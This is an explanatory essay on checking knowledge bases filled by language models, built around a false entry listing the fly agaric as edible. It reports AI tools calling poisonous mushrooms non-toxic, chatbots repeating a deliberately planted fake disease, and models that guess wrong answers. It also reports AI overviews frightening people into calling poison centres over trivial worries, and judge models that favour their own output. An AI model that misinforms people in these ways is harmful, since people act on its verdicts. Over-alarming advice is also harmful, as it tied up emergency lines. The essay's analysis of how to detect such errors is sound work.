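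The expected harm per person is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm. ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) provides rough probabilities. Between July and December 2024, 1,363 people with symptoms contacted French poison centres after eating mushrooms. Of these cases, 3.1% (about 42) were severe, including three deaths.

The costs below are invented, on a scale where throwing away a basket of good mushrooms costs 1:

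| Outcome of eating a poisonous mushroom | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not severe | 96.9% | 100 | 97 |
| Severe, but the person survives | 2.86% | 10,000 | 286 |
| Death | 0.22% | 1,000,000 | 2,201 |
| Total | | | 2,584 |

On these numbers, acting on a false "edible" causes about 2,600 times as much expected harm per person as acting on a false "poisonous", although both lists score 99%.

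The calculation also gives a rule for doubtful species. If p is the chance that a species is poisonous, the expected loss is 2,584 × p from listing it as edible and 1 − p from leaving it out. Leaving it out is better whenever p is above 1 in 2,585, or about 0.04%. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a mushroom is safe should still leave it off the list.

Deaths make up 85% of the total, so the result depends heavily on their weight. Halving that weight lowers the ratio from about 2,600 to about 1,500, which hardly changes the advice. The probabilities are also crude because they cover only people who already had symptoms and combine all species. They probably overstate the risk of death from a fly agaric and certainly understate it for a death cap.

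The harm from a false alarm is less certain, because it can be much greater than a wasted basket. Agence France-Presse's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026) reports that anxious callers have swamped French poison centres since Google launched its AI overviews on 23 July. They ask about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, says callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool in at least half of calls. Some apologise for calling about something they consider minor, and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number.

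The Marseille centre was recently getting 140% more calls than before. It has a single phone line, which emergency doctors also use when they need an antidote for a patient in a coma. The centre's head warns that the wait could have serious consequences.

Suppose that in the example, one false alarm in 10,000 delayed treatment long enough for someone to die. The average harm from a false alarm would rise from 1 to 101, and the ratio would fall from about 2,600 to about 26. A false "edible" would still be much worse, but a designer could no longer treat excessive caution as harmless.

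### People who ate mushrooms after an AI tool's verdict

Most of the documented poisonings involve photos. A photo tool has to identify the species and determine whether it is edible. An app can look up edibility in a stored entry, so a false entry could lead to a poisoning even if the app identified the mushroom correctly. It is rarely clear from the reports which step failed, but misidentification from the photo is more likely. These cases therefore show how people act on a wrong verdict, but they aren't evidence of errors in a knowledge base.

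In a Wuhan case reported by *Changjiang Daily* (长江日报, *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天*, 2026), a family of three picked wild mushrooms that looked like an edible species and ate them after an AI tool identified them as "non-toxic". The mushrooms contained amatoxins, the group of poisons found in death caps. All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure. He recovered after eight days in hospital.

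人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the health service of the *People's Daily*, says instead that the AI tool gave no warning that the mushrooms were poisonous, which is weaker than calling them non-toxic. If that is what happened, the family made a closed-world assumption by taking the lack of a warning to mean there was no danger. Neither article names the tool or reproduces its reply, so we can't tell which version is right.

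The parents also said they had years of experience picking mushrooms and used the AI as an extra precaution. The tool failed to stop them, but they might have eaten the mushrooms without it.

When a recognition app wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, the error can continue to do harm after the meal. Amatoxin poisoning often has a phase of a day or two in which the vomiting stops while the poison attacks the liver. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that patients may delay seeking help because an app has reassured them.

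A man in Zhuji, a city in eastern China, picked mushrooms near his home and ate them for lunch after an AI tool indicated that they weren't poisonous. By the afternoon he had diarrhoea and aching arms. Tests showed acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown, with one muscle enzyme at about 100 times its normal level. He recovered after intensive care. The report in 科技日报 doesn't name the species or the tool. On 18 August 2026, a reporter asked several leading AI tools about identifying mushrooms, and each returned a warning that it couldn't reliably recognise poisonous ones. The man's tool may have given a similar warning that went unreported.

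Public Citizen describes two earlier U.S. poisonings involving mushroom-identification apps. A family of four in Oregon needed hospital treatment in 2015, and a man in Ohio needed emergency treatment in 2022. The Ohio case is better evidence that the app caused the poisoning, because the man said he wouldn't have picked the mushrooms without his phone. Public Citizen attributes such errors partly to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's decisions too much. Experienced foragers usually say how sure they are, but apps tend to present a result without indicating any uncertainty.

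The French evidence concerns a trend, not individual patients. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports 211 mushroom poisonings in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October 2026, up from 74 a year earlier, and blames AI in the headline. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, writes only that specialists "suspect" AI. According to Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), on the French government's information site, poison centres found that wrong identifications by smartphone apps had contributed to the confusion between species, but only "in some cases".

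None of these three sources reports how many of the poisoned people had used an app. ANSES counted 30 such people among 1,923 poisonings in 2022, or 1.6%, up from six in 2021. At the same rate, about three of the 211 people in Nouvelle-Aquitaine would have used an app. To explain the whole increase of 137 cases, apps would have to have caused about 65% of that month's poisonings. App use has surely grown since 2022, but a rise that large would be surprising. A good year for mushrooms could explain many of the extra cases, since mushroom growth depends on temperature and humidity.

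In the 2022 figures, nearly half of the pickers had asked another person to identify their mushrooms, so mistaken human advice was far more common among the poisoned than mistaken identifications by apps. The figures don't show how many foragers asked a friend or used an app and weren't poisoned, so we can't conclude that apps are safer than people.

### When other systems copy the error

A false entry can also spread to systems its author never heard of. A chatbot with a search tool may find it on a web page and repeat it. A model may learn it during training, and then deleting the page won't remove it from the model.

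A team at the University of Gothenburg, led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, showed how easily this can happen by inventing a disease. They called it "bixonimania", a condition with sore eyes and dark eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In spring 2024, they described it in a blog post and two fake research papers. They planted plenty of clues for human readers, including a lead author at a university that doesn't exist and an acknowledgement thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy, which is from *Star Trek*.

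Chatbots still treated bixonimania as real. Microsoft Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. In March 2026, the medical journal *Cureus* retracted a real paper that had cited one of the fake ones.

People planted this falsehood, so the experiment doesn't show a model's own error entering the literature. Bixonimania is also an invented disease, so checking a register of diseases would catch it. But if chatbots repeat it even though its researchers thank Starfleet Academy, they are unlikely to catch a plausible false statement about a real mushroom.

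A smaller example involves a detail that nobody planted. 新浪网's *AI识别野生蘑菇“无毒” 浙江男子吃完进ICU，肌酸激酶28771U/L，AI识菇到底靠不靠谱？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina about the dangers of AI mushroom identification, ends with a note that AI generated it. It describes the sick child in the Wuhan poisoning as a four-year-old girl, while *Changjiang Daily* describes a nine-year-old boy. A table in the Sina article lists the girl under confirmed facts, not under unverified claims. The table also lists the outcome of the treatment as undisclosed, although *Changjiang Daily* had reported the boy's recovery six weeks earlier.

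The AI probably repeated an existing mistake rather than inventing the girl. She also appears in the headline of the article by 人民日报健康客户端, above a text about a nine-year-old boy, and the Sina article attributes its version to a social media post. The generated article gave the mistake a more reliable label, and a program that extracted facts from it would have no sign that the age was in doubt.

AI-written books could carry errors in the same way. Public Citizen reports that so many apparently AI-generated books appeared on Amazon in 2023 that the company limited how many a person could publish per day. A book about foraging looks like an independent source, even if its list of edible species came from a model.

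This matters for anyone who verifies entries by counting sources. Suppose Gemma's mushroom list goes online, three recipe sites copy it, and a later model trains on those sites. A designer who then checks the fly agaric would find it listed as edible on four web pages and in the later model's answer. These would look like five independent sources, but all of them would come from one answer by Gemma.

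Corrections can spread too. After a news article exposed the bixonimania experiment, several AI systems began giving correct answers about it. But the invented disease made international news, and a false entry about an obscure mushroom is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

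## Checking entries against outside evidence

An evidence check compares an entry with a source outside the model that produced it, such as a toxicologist's list. Good sources describe the fly agaric and the chanterelle differently, so this check can accept one mushroom's entry and reject the other's. Checks on form, similarity and agreement treat the two entries alike because they use only the entry, the schema or the answers of language models.

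Asking the model again is a poor substitute for checking outside evidence. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) took 100 statements about marriages from a knowledge base that GPT-4.1 had filled, and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing reverse of each one (if A's spouse is B, who is B's spouse?). GPT-4.1 gave the matching person in 9 cases, gave no answer in 13, and made something up in the other 78.

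### From an entry to a verdict

For "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom", an evidence check could run like this:

1. Turn the entry into a claim that a source could settle. For a nutrition coach, that might be "*Amanita muscaria* is safe to eat after ordinary cooking".
2. Retrieve sources. The program searches for the species and its toxicity, and keeps the relevant passages.
3. Compare each passage with the claim. A field guide that lists the species as poisonous contradicts it. A page about the trees it grows under is silent.
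4. Record the verdict along with the passage, its source, the date and whoever made the comparison. This is the entry's provenance, and it lets someone else repeat the check.

A person or a language model with a search tool can do all this. The agent in *AgentKGV* (2026) writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether it has enough evidence for a verdict. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to a maximum number of turns. But it can also choose at the start to judge the entry from its own knowledge, and then the verdict is only a second opinion from a model, without outside evidence.

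*Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) prompts a model to work out what evidence is missing, call a tool, and repeat. The model finishes with "Correct" or "Incorrect" and an explanation based on the evidence. The explanation is useful provenance, but because a model wrote it, a designer should also store the passages it is based on.

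Both systems have only two verdicts. Nobody has tested the toxicity of most North American mushroom species, and the sources don't cover it, so either verdict would be a guess.

### How the check fails

A search for outside evidence can appear to confirm a false entry when two things share a name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base filled entirely from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One entry lists Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. The name presumably referred to his mother, but the program linked it to a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later. A search for the two names would probably find support for the entry, even though the entry is linked to the wrong woman. The same could happen with a common name shared by two kinds of mushroom.

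The search can be too crude. Ghosh and colleagues describe an automatic check that searches for an entry's subject and object, but not the relation between them, and gives the top five snippets to a judge model. For the fly agaric, the query would be "Amanita muscaria edible mushroom". One of the snippets might well come from a page about boiling the mushroom to make it edible, which the judge could mistake for evidence that it is an edible species.

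Sources can be wrong or out of date, as with the plant-disease paper that calls the brown roll-rim an important edible mushroom. It helps to rank sources by authority and date before reading their claims, and to count several copies of one list as one source.

Silence causes trouble in both directions. If a page describes the fly agaric's cap and habitat without mentioning poison, a careless judge may treat it as support. A judge can also treat a lack of support as a contradiction, and the GPTKB 2.0 paper contains some evidence of this. It uses four labels:

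- True: web sources directly support the entry.
- Plausible: the entry is consistent with the sources, but none of them states it.
- Implausible: the entry is inconsistent with the sources.
- False: the sources contradict the entry.

"Plausible" roughly means that the outside evidence neither confirms nor contradicts an entry. There is little difference between "implausible" and "false", and the paper's example of an implausible entry gives a second railway station where the distance to it should be, which is more of a formatting mistake than an unlikely fact.

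Hu and colleagues compared three models as judges. None of them saw a description of the entry's subject. The "implausible" column is what remains after the other three:

| Judge | Search queries | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed templates | 79.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Written by the judge | 76.2% | 19.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
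| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by the judge | 83.9% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

The three judges roughly agree on how many entries are true. But Llama labeled a fifth of the entries false and none plausible, while the other two labeled most of the doubtful entries "plausible". I think Llama most likely treated a lack of evidence as contradiction. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because Llama was a different model and also searched differently.

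Finally, the judge may share the error it should catch. A model that associates the fly agaric with edible mushrooms may read an ambiguous passage as saying that it is edible. Hu and colleagues warn that the judge in their main automatic evaluation could be biased because it was given a description of each subject written by a language model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work, though this is indirect evidence because the tasks were research, not fact-checking. A simple precaution is to have the judge quote the sentence that supports its verdict, then use ordinary software to confirm that the sentence appears in the source.

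### What checks found in a knowledge base from GPT-4.1

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each new thing named in the answer, and so on. The process took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million things.

An automatic check of 1,000 random triples against web search results labelled 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. People checked another 100 and found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. Most of the remaining 11% could not be judged because part of the triple made no sense.

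The software had forced every answer into the triple format, so a format check would have passed all of the false ones. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32, the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. One triple lists William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. He represented Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district. Another nine triples had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent, and nine had a dubious relation, such as "method" linking a television series to its number in a film database.

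So the most common failure had the same structure as the mushroom entry, with a real subject and an object that was on topic but wrong. Although the sample was only fifty triples, 64% is a large share.

The error rate varied by subject, from 17.5% for locations to 27.3% for politics. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate. The politics result, 27.3% false and none labelled plausible, is what 3 false triples out of 11 would give, so I'd want a larger sample before trying to explain it.

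### Why the newer version looks so much better

GPTKB 2.0 has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. It took 70 days and $6,992 to build. One of its authors checked 200 triples by hand, and a model with web search checked 1,000:

| Who checked | Triples | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| A model with web search | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

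GPTKB v1.5 and GPTKB 2.0 used different judges, and the choice of judge greatly affects the measured share of false triples, so the drop from 19.5% to 0.5% in about a year may not reflect a real improvement. The GPTKB 2.0 judge most like the old one, Llama 4 Scout with fixed queries, labeled 19.9% of the triples false, slightly more than the 19.5% in v1.5.

The hand-checked figures aren't comparable either. For GPTKB 2.0, the person checking could see a description of each subject, which makes a triple easier to understand and so easier to confirm. While choosing a model for the project, Hu and colleagues also checked a sample of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions, and 83.5% were true. That is still better than the 75% for v1.5, but the improvement is less than half as large as the one between the two hand-checked figures.

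The evaluations also used different numbers of labels, three in the older one and four in the newer. The newer program separates things that share a name, so it can query the model about the city of Munich without getting facts about the film *Munich*. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, notes that the wording of the prompt affects the resulting knowledge base. GPT-5.1 probably does contain more factual knowledge than GPT-4.1, but these numbers don't show how much more.

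*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a shorter paper on the same knowledge base, reports 80.0% true and 7.7% false when the judge sees no description. Those figures match the average of the three judges in the table above, so the 7.7% averages one judge at 19.9% with two below 2%.

The two GPTKB 2.0 samples also had different labelers, a person for one and a model for the other. If both applied the same standard, a gap as large as 2.0% against 0.5% would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so chance is a possible explanation but not the obvious one. The model used the label "plausible" twice as often as the person did, and may have applied it to some triples that a person would have called false.

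People don't apply the labels uniformly either. A second author labelled 100 of the 200 triples and agreed with the first on 90. They would have agreed on about 85 by chance, because they labelled 90% and 94.5% of their triples true.

### From four false triples to a million

The 2.0% comes from 4 false triples out of 200. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

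(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 200, this gives (0.0296 ± 0.0217) / 1.0192, or roughly 0.8% to 5%. For 38.4 million triples, that means 300,000 to 1.9 million false ones.

The model's 5 false triples out of 1,000 give an interval of 0.2% to 1.2%, or about 80,000 to 450,000 false triples. The larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge systematically labels subtle falsehoods "plausible", the estimate would still be wrong even after checking a million triples.

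Most of these errors would be as harmless as a wrong railway distance. The percentages don't show how many are like the mushroom.

### How often current models guess

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 are no longer the strongest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a useful test for newer ones. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model can decline to answer, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

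The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of the model's responses that weren't correct were wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% right answers and a hallucination rate of 11% for that model. Gemini 4 Argon got 10 points fewer right, with a rate of 4%. The table adds two Claude models. Entries marked "about" follow from the net scores, and the last column follows from the other two:

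| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 69% | 22 |

OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers than Astra.

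The model that answers the most questions correctly is therefore not necessarily the best one to fill a knowledge base. For every hundred questions this hard, Fable 5.1 would supply 20 more correct entries and 20 more false entries than Argon.

The questions are deliberately difficult, and the current version leaves out those that most models could answer, so an ordinary knowledge base would have a lower error rate. The test also mainly measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Gemma could say that the fly agaric was poisonous, so a low hallucination rate on this test wouldn't rule out mistakes like Gemma's.

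### Screening ten thousand entries

Suppose 2% of 10,000 entries are false, and a check catches 67% of the false entries and wrongly flags 7% of the correct ones. The 67% and 7% rates come from Sinha's test of GPT-4o-mini as a judge of question-answering, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

1. There are 200 false entries and 9,800 correct ones.
2. The check flags 134 of the false entries (67% of 200).
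3. It also flags 686 correct entries (7% of 9,800).
4. That makes 820 flagged entries, and only 134 of them, or 16%, are false.
5. Of the 9,180 entries that pass, 66 are false, or 0.7%.

The result depends heavily on how many entries were false to begin with:

| | 2% false at the start | 20% false at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False entries flagged | 134 | 1,340 |
| Correct entries flagged | 686 | 560 |
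| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 71% |
| False entries that pass | 66 | 660 |
| Share of passed entries that are false | 0.7% | 8.1% |

In the cleaner knowledge base, deleting every entry the check flags would remove five correct entries for each false one. That might be acceptable for a list of mushrooms, where a missing chanterelle does little harm, but not for a hospital's list of drug allergies. People could instead read the 820 flagged entries, which is far less work than reading 10,000.

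### Whether a reviewer would notice

Having people review flagged entries only helps if they recognise the false ones. In the experiments with questions such as the one about Moses and the Ark, people missed about half the wrong names even when they knew the right ones.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older language models with newer, larger ones that had received more training from human feedback. The newer models avoided questions less often and gave plausible wrong answers more often, and people who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The tasks included sums and anagrams, so the results don't provide an error rate for reviewers of a knowledge base. The models are also several generations old.

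If reviewers missed half of the false entries flagged in the screening example, they would remove 67 of the 134. The other 67 would go back into the knowledge base along with the 66 that the check did not flag, leaving 133 of the original 200 false entries.

Asking reviewers to find a source and copy out the sentence that supports the entry should work better than asking "Does this look right?", which relies on them noticing an error. They then have to look up every species, including the ones they think they know. This takes much longer, and a reviewer can still choose a bad source.

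### What a clean sample establishes

A team without the time to read everything might check 300 random entries and find no errors. If a share p of all entries is false, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, assuming that the reviewers never miss one:

| False entries out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 has none |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

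If a team checks a random sample of about 300 entries and finds no errors, that is good evidence that no more than about 1% of all entries are false. If the error rate were higher, the team would find an error in a sample that size at least 95% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 entries without an error.

Checking a random sample of entries provides almost no evidence that a particular dangerous entry is absent. If the entry on the fly agaric is the only false one among 10,000, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time.

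If reviewers overlook errors, the calculation also sets the limit too low. If they miss half, the same clean sample only limits the false share to about 2%, or 200 entries. The limit applies only to the knowledge base as a whole. A random sample of 300 might contain one or two mushrooms, far too few to estimate the error rate among mushroom entries.

### Leaving an entry unknown

The easiest way to avoid a false entry is to let the model answer "unknown". A designer can store that value and have the menu planner leave out any food marked with it.

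GPTKB 2.0 lets the model express some uncertainty. Its prompt instructs the model to return an empty list if it has no information about the subject, and the name-matching step has an "unsure" option. But the model has no way to mark a single fact as doubtful, as a person might when they have heard of a mushroom but aren't sure whether it is edible.

The two Gemini models roughly illustrate the tradeoff. Argon answers wrongly less than half as often as Carbon, but also gives 10 fewer right answers per hundred questions. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a list of edible mushrooms. An "unknown" option would help less with errors like Gemma's, because a model has to be uncertain about an answer to choose "unknown" instead.

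### Requiring a source

A stricter rule is to keep only entries that come with a supporting passage. No entry in GPTKB 2.0 would pass, because its triples have no references, and Hu and colleagues say that adding them afterwards would be challenging at this scale. Its website shows the chain of questions that led to each fact and the names that the program merged, but this provenance isn't evidence that the fact is true.

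The program that retrieves the sources should fill in the reference. If the model writes the reference from memory, it may cite a real publication that has nothing to do with the claim.

Rejecting entries that lack outside support removes some correct ones. In the automatic evaluation of GPTKB 2.0, 7.2% of the triples weren't directly supported, which is about 2.8 million in the whole knowledge base. Only one in fourteen of the unsupported triples was labelled false. The loss would be worst for obscure subjects, which are often why people ask a model. Wikidata, the most convenient reference, has no entry for 36.8% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0.

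Checking also costs money. Building GPTKB 2.0 with GPT-5.1 and a smaller related model cost about a fiftieth of a cent per triple. If searching and judging cost one cent per triple, checking everything would cost $384,000, or 55 times as much as building it. Human checkers would need nearly two million hours at three minutes per triple.

Building a knowledge base is also getting easier. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) present a website where users can generate one on any topic. They evaluated its speed, scalability and ability to distinguish things with similar names. These tests don't measure whether the facts are true, so someone who generates a knowledge base of wild foods would have to check that themselves.

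### Using a list that somebody already maintains

Some classes have an official list of all their members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, which actually has 21. Hu and colleagues explain that the program sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities. Comparing the class with the official list would quickly expose the extra members.

Mushrooms are harder to check because the two kinds of list fail in opposite ways. The program can reject any entry that appears on a list of poisonous species, for example through a disjointness rule, but it will still accept untested species and poisonous ones entered under a synonym the list lacks. The synonym problem is realistic, since 9 of the 100 alternative names that Hu and colleagues checked in GPTKB 2.0 pointed to the wrong thing.

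A program that uses a list of approved species accepts only what is on the list, so it rejects untested species and unrecognised synonyms. The worst result is usually that an edible species, such as the chanterelle, is missing. For anything people will eat, the approved list is the better choice.

The model then adds little for this class beyond recipes or translations. Someone also has to keep the list current, because older lists included the brown roll-rim.

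### Reading everything that could kill

Where no good list exists, the remaining option is for a qualified person to check every entry in the dangerous classes against sources. Screening alone isn't enough, because 0.7% of the entries that passed in the example above were false. Leaving a mushroom out was the better choice whenever the chance that it was poisonous was above 0.04%, given the invented harm figures used earlier for a mistaken meal.

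Reviewing every entry in the dangerous classes is practical if those classes are small. Suppose the coach lists 40 wild mushrooms, and two mycologists, working separately, each spend half an hour on every entry. The review takes 40 hours of work in total. If each mycologist misses 10% of the errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1%. If they learned from the same outdated field guide, they may miss the same errors, and the share that gets through could be closer to 10%.

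Someone also has to decide which classes are dangerous. At a minute per class, this would take less than an hour for the coach's schema, which has 54 classes, and about 1,100 hours for GPTKB 2.0, which has 66,523. The danger also isn't always obvious from a class's name, as with "Infusion", which sounds harmless but can include chemotherapy.

Each review needs a date and a list of the sources used, since new evidence can change the verdict. A careful mycologist who approved the yellow knight mushroom as edible in 2000 could have cited centuries of European cooking as evidence, but the French poisoning cases were reported a year later.
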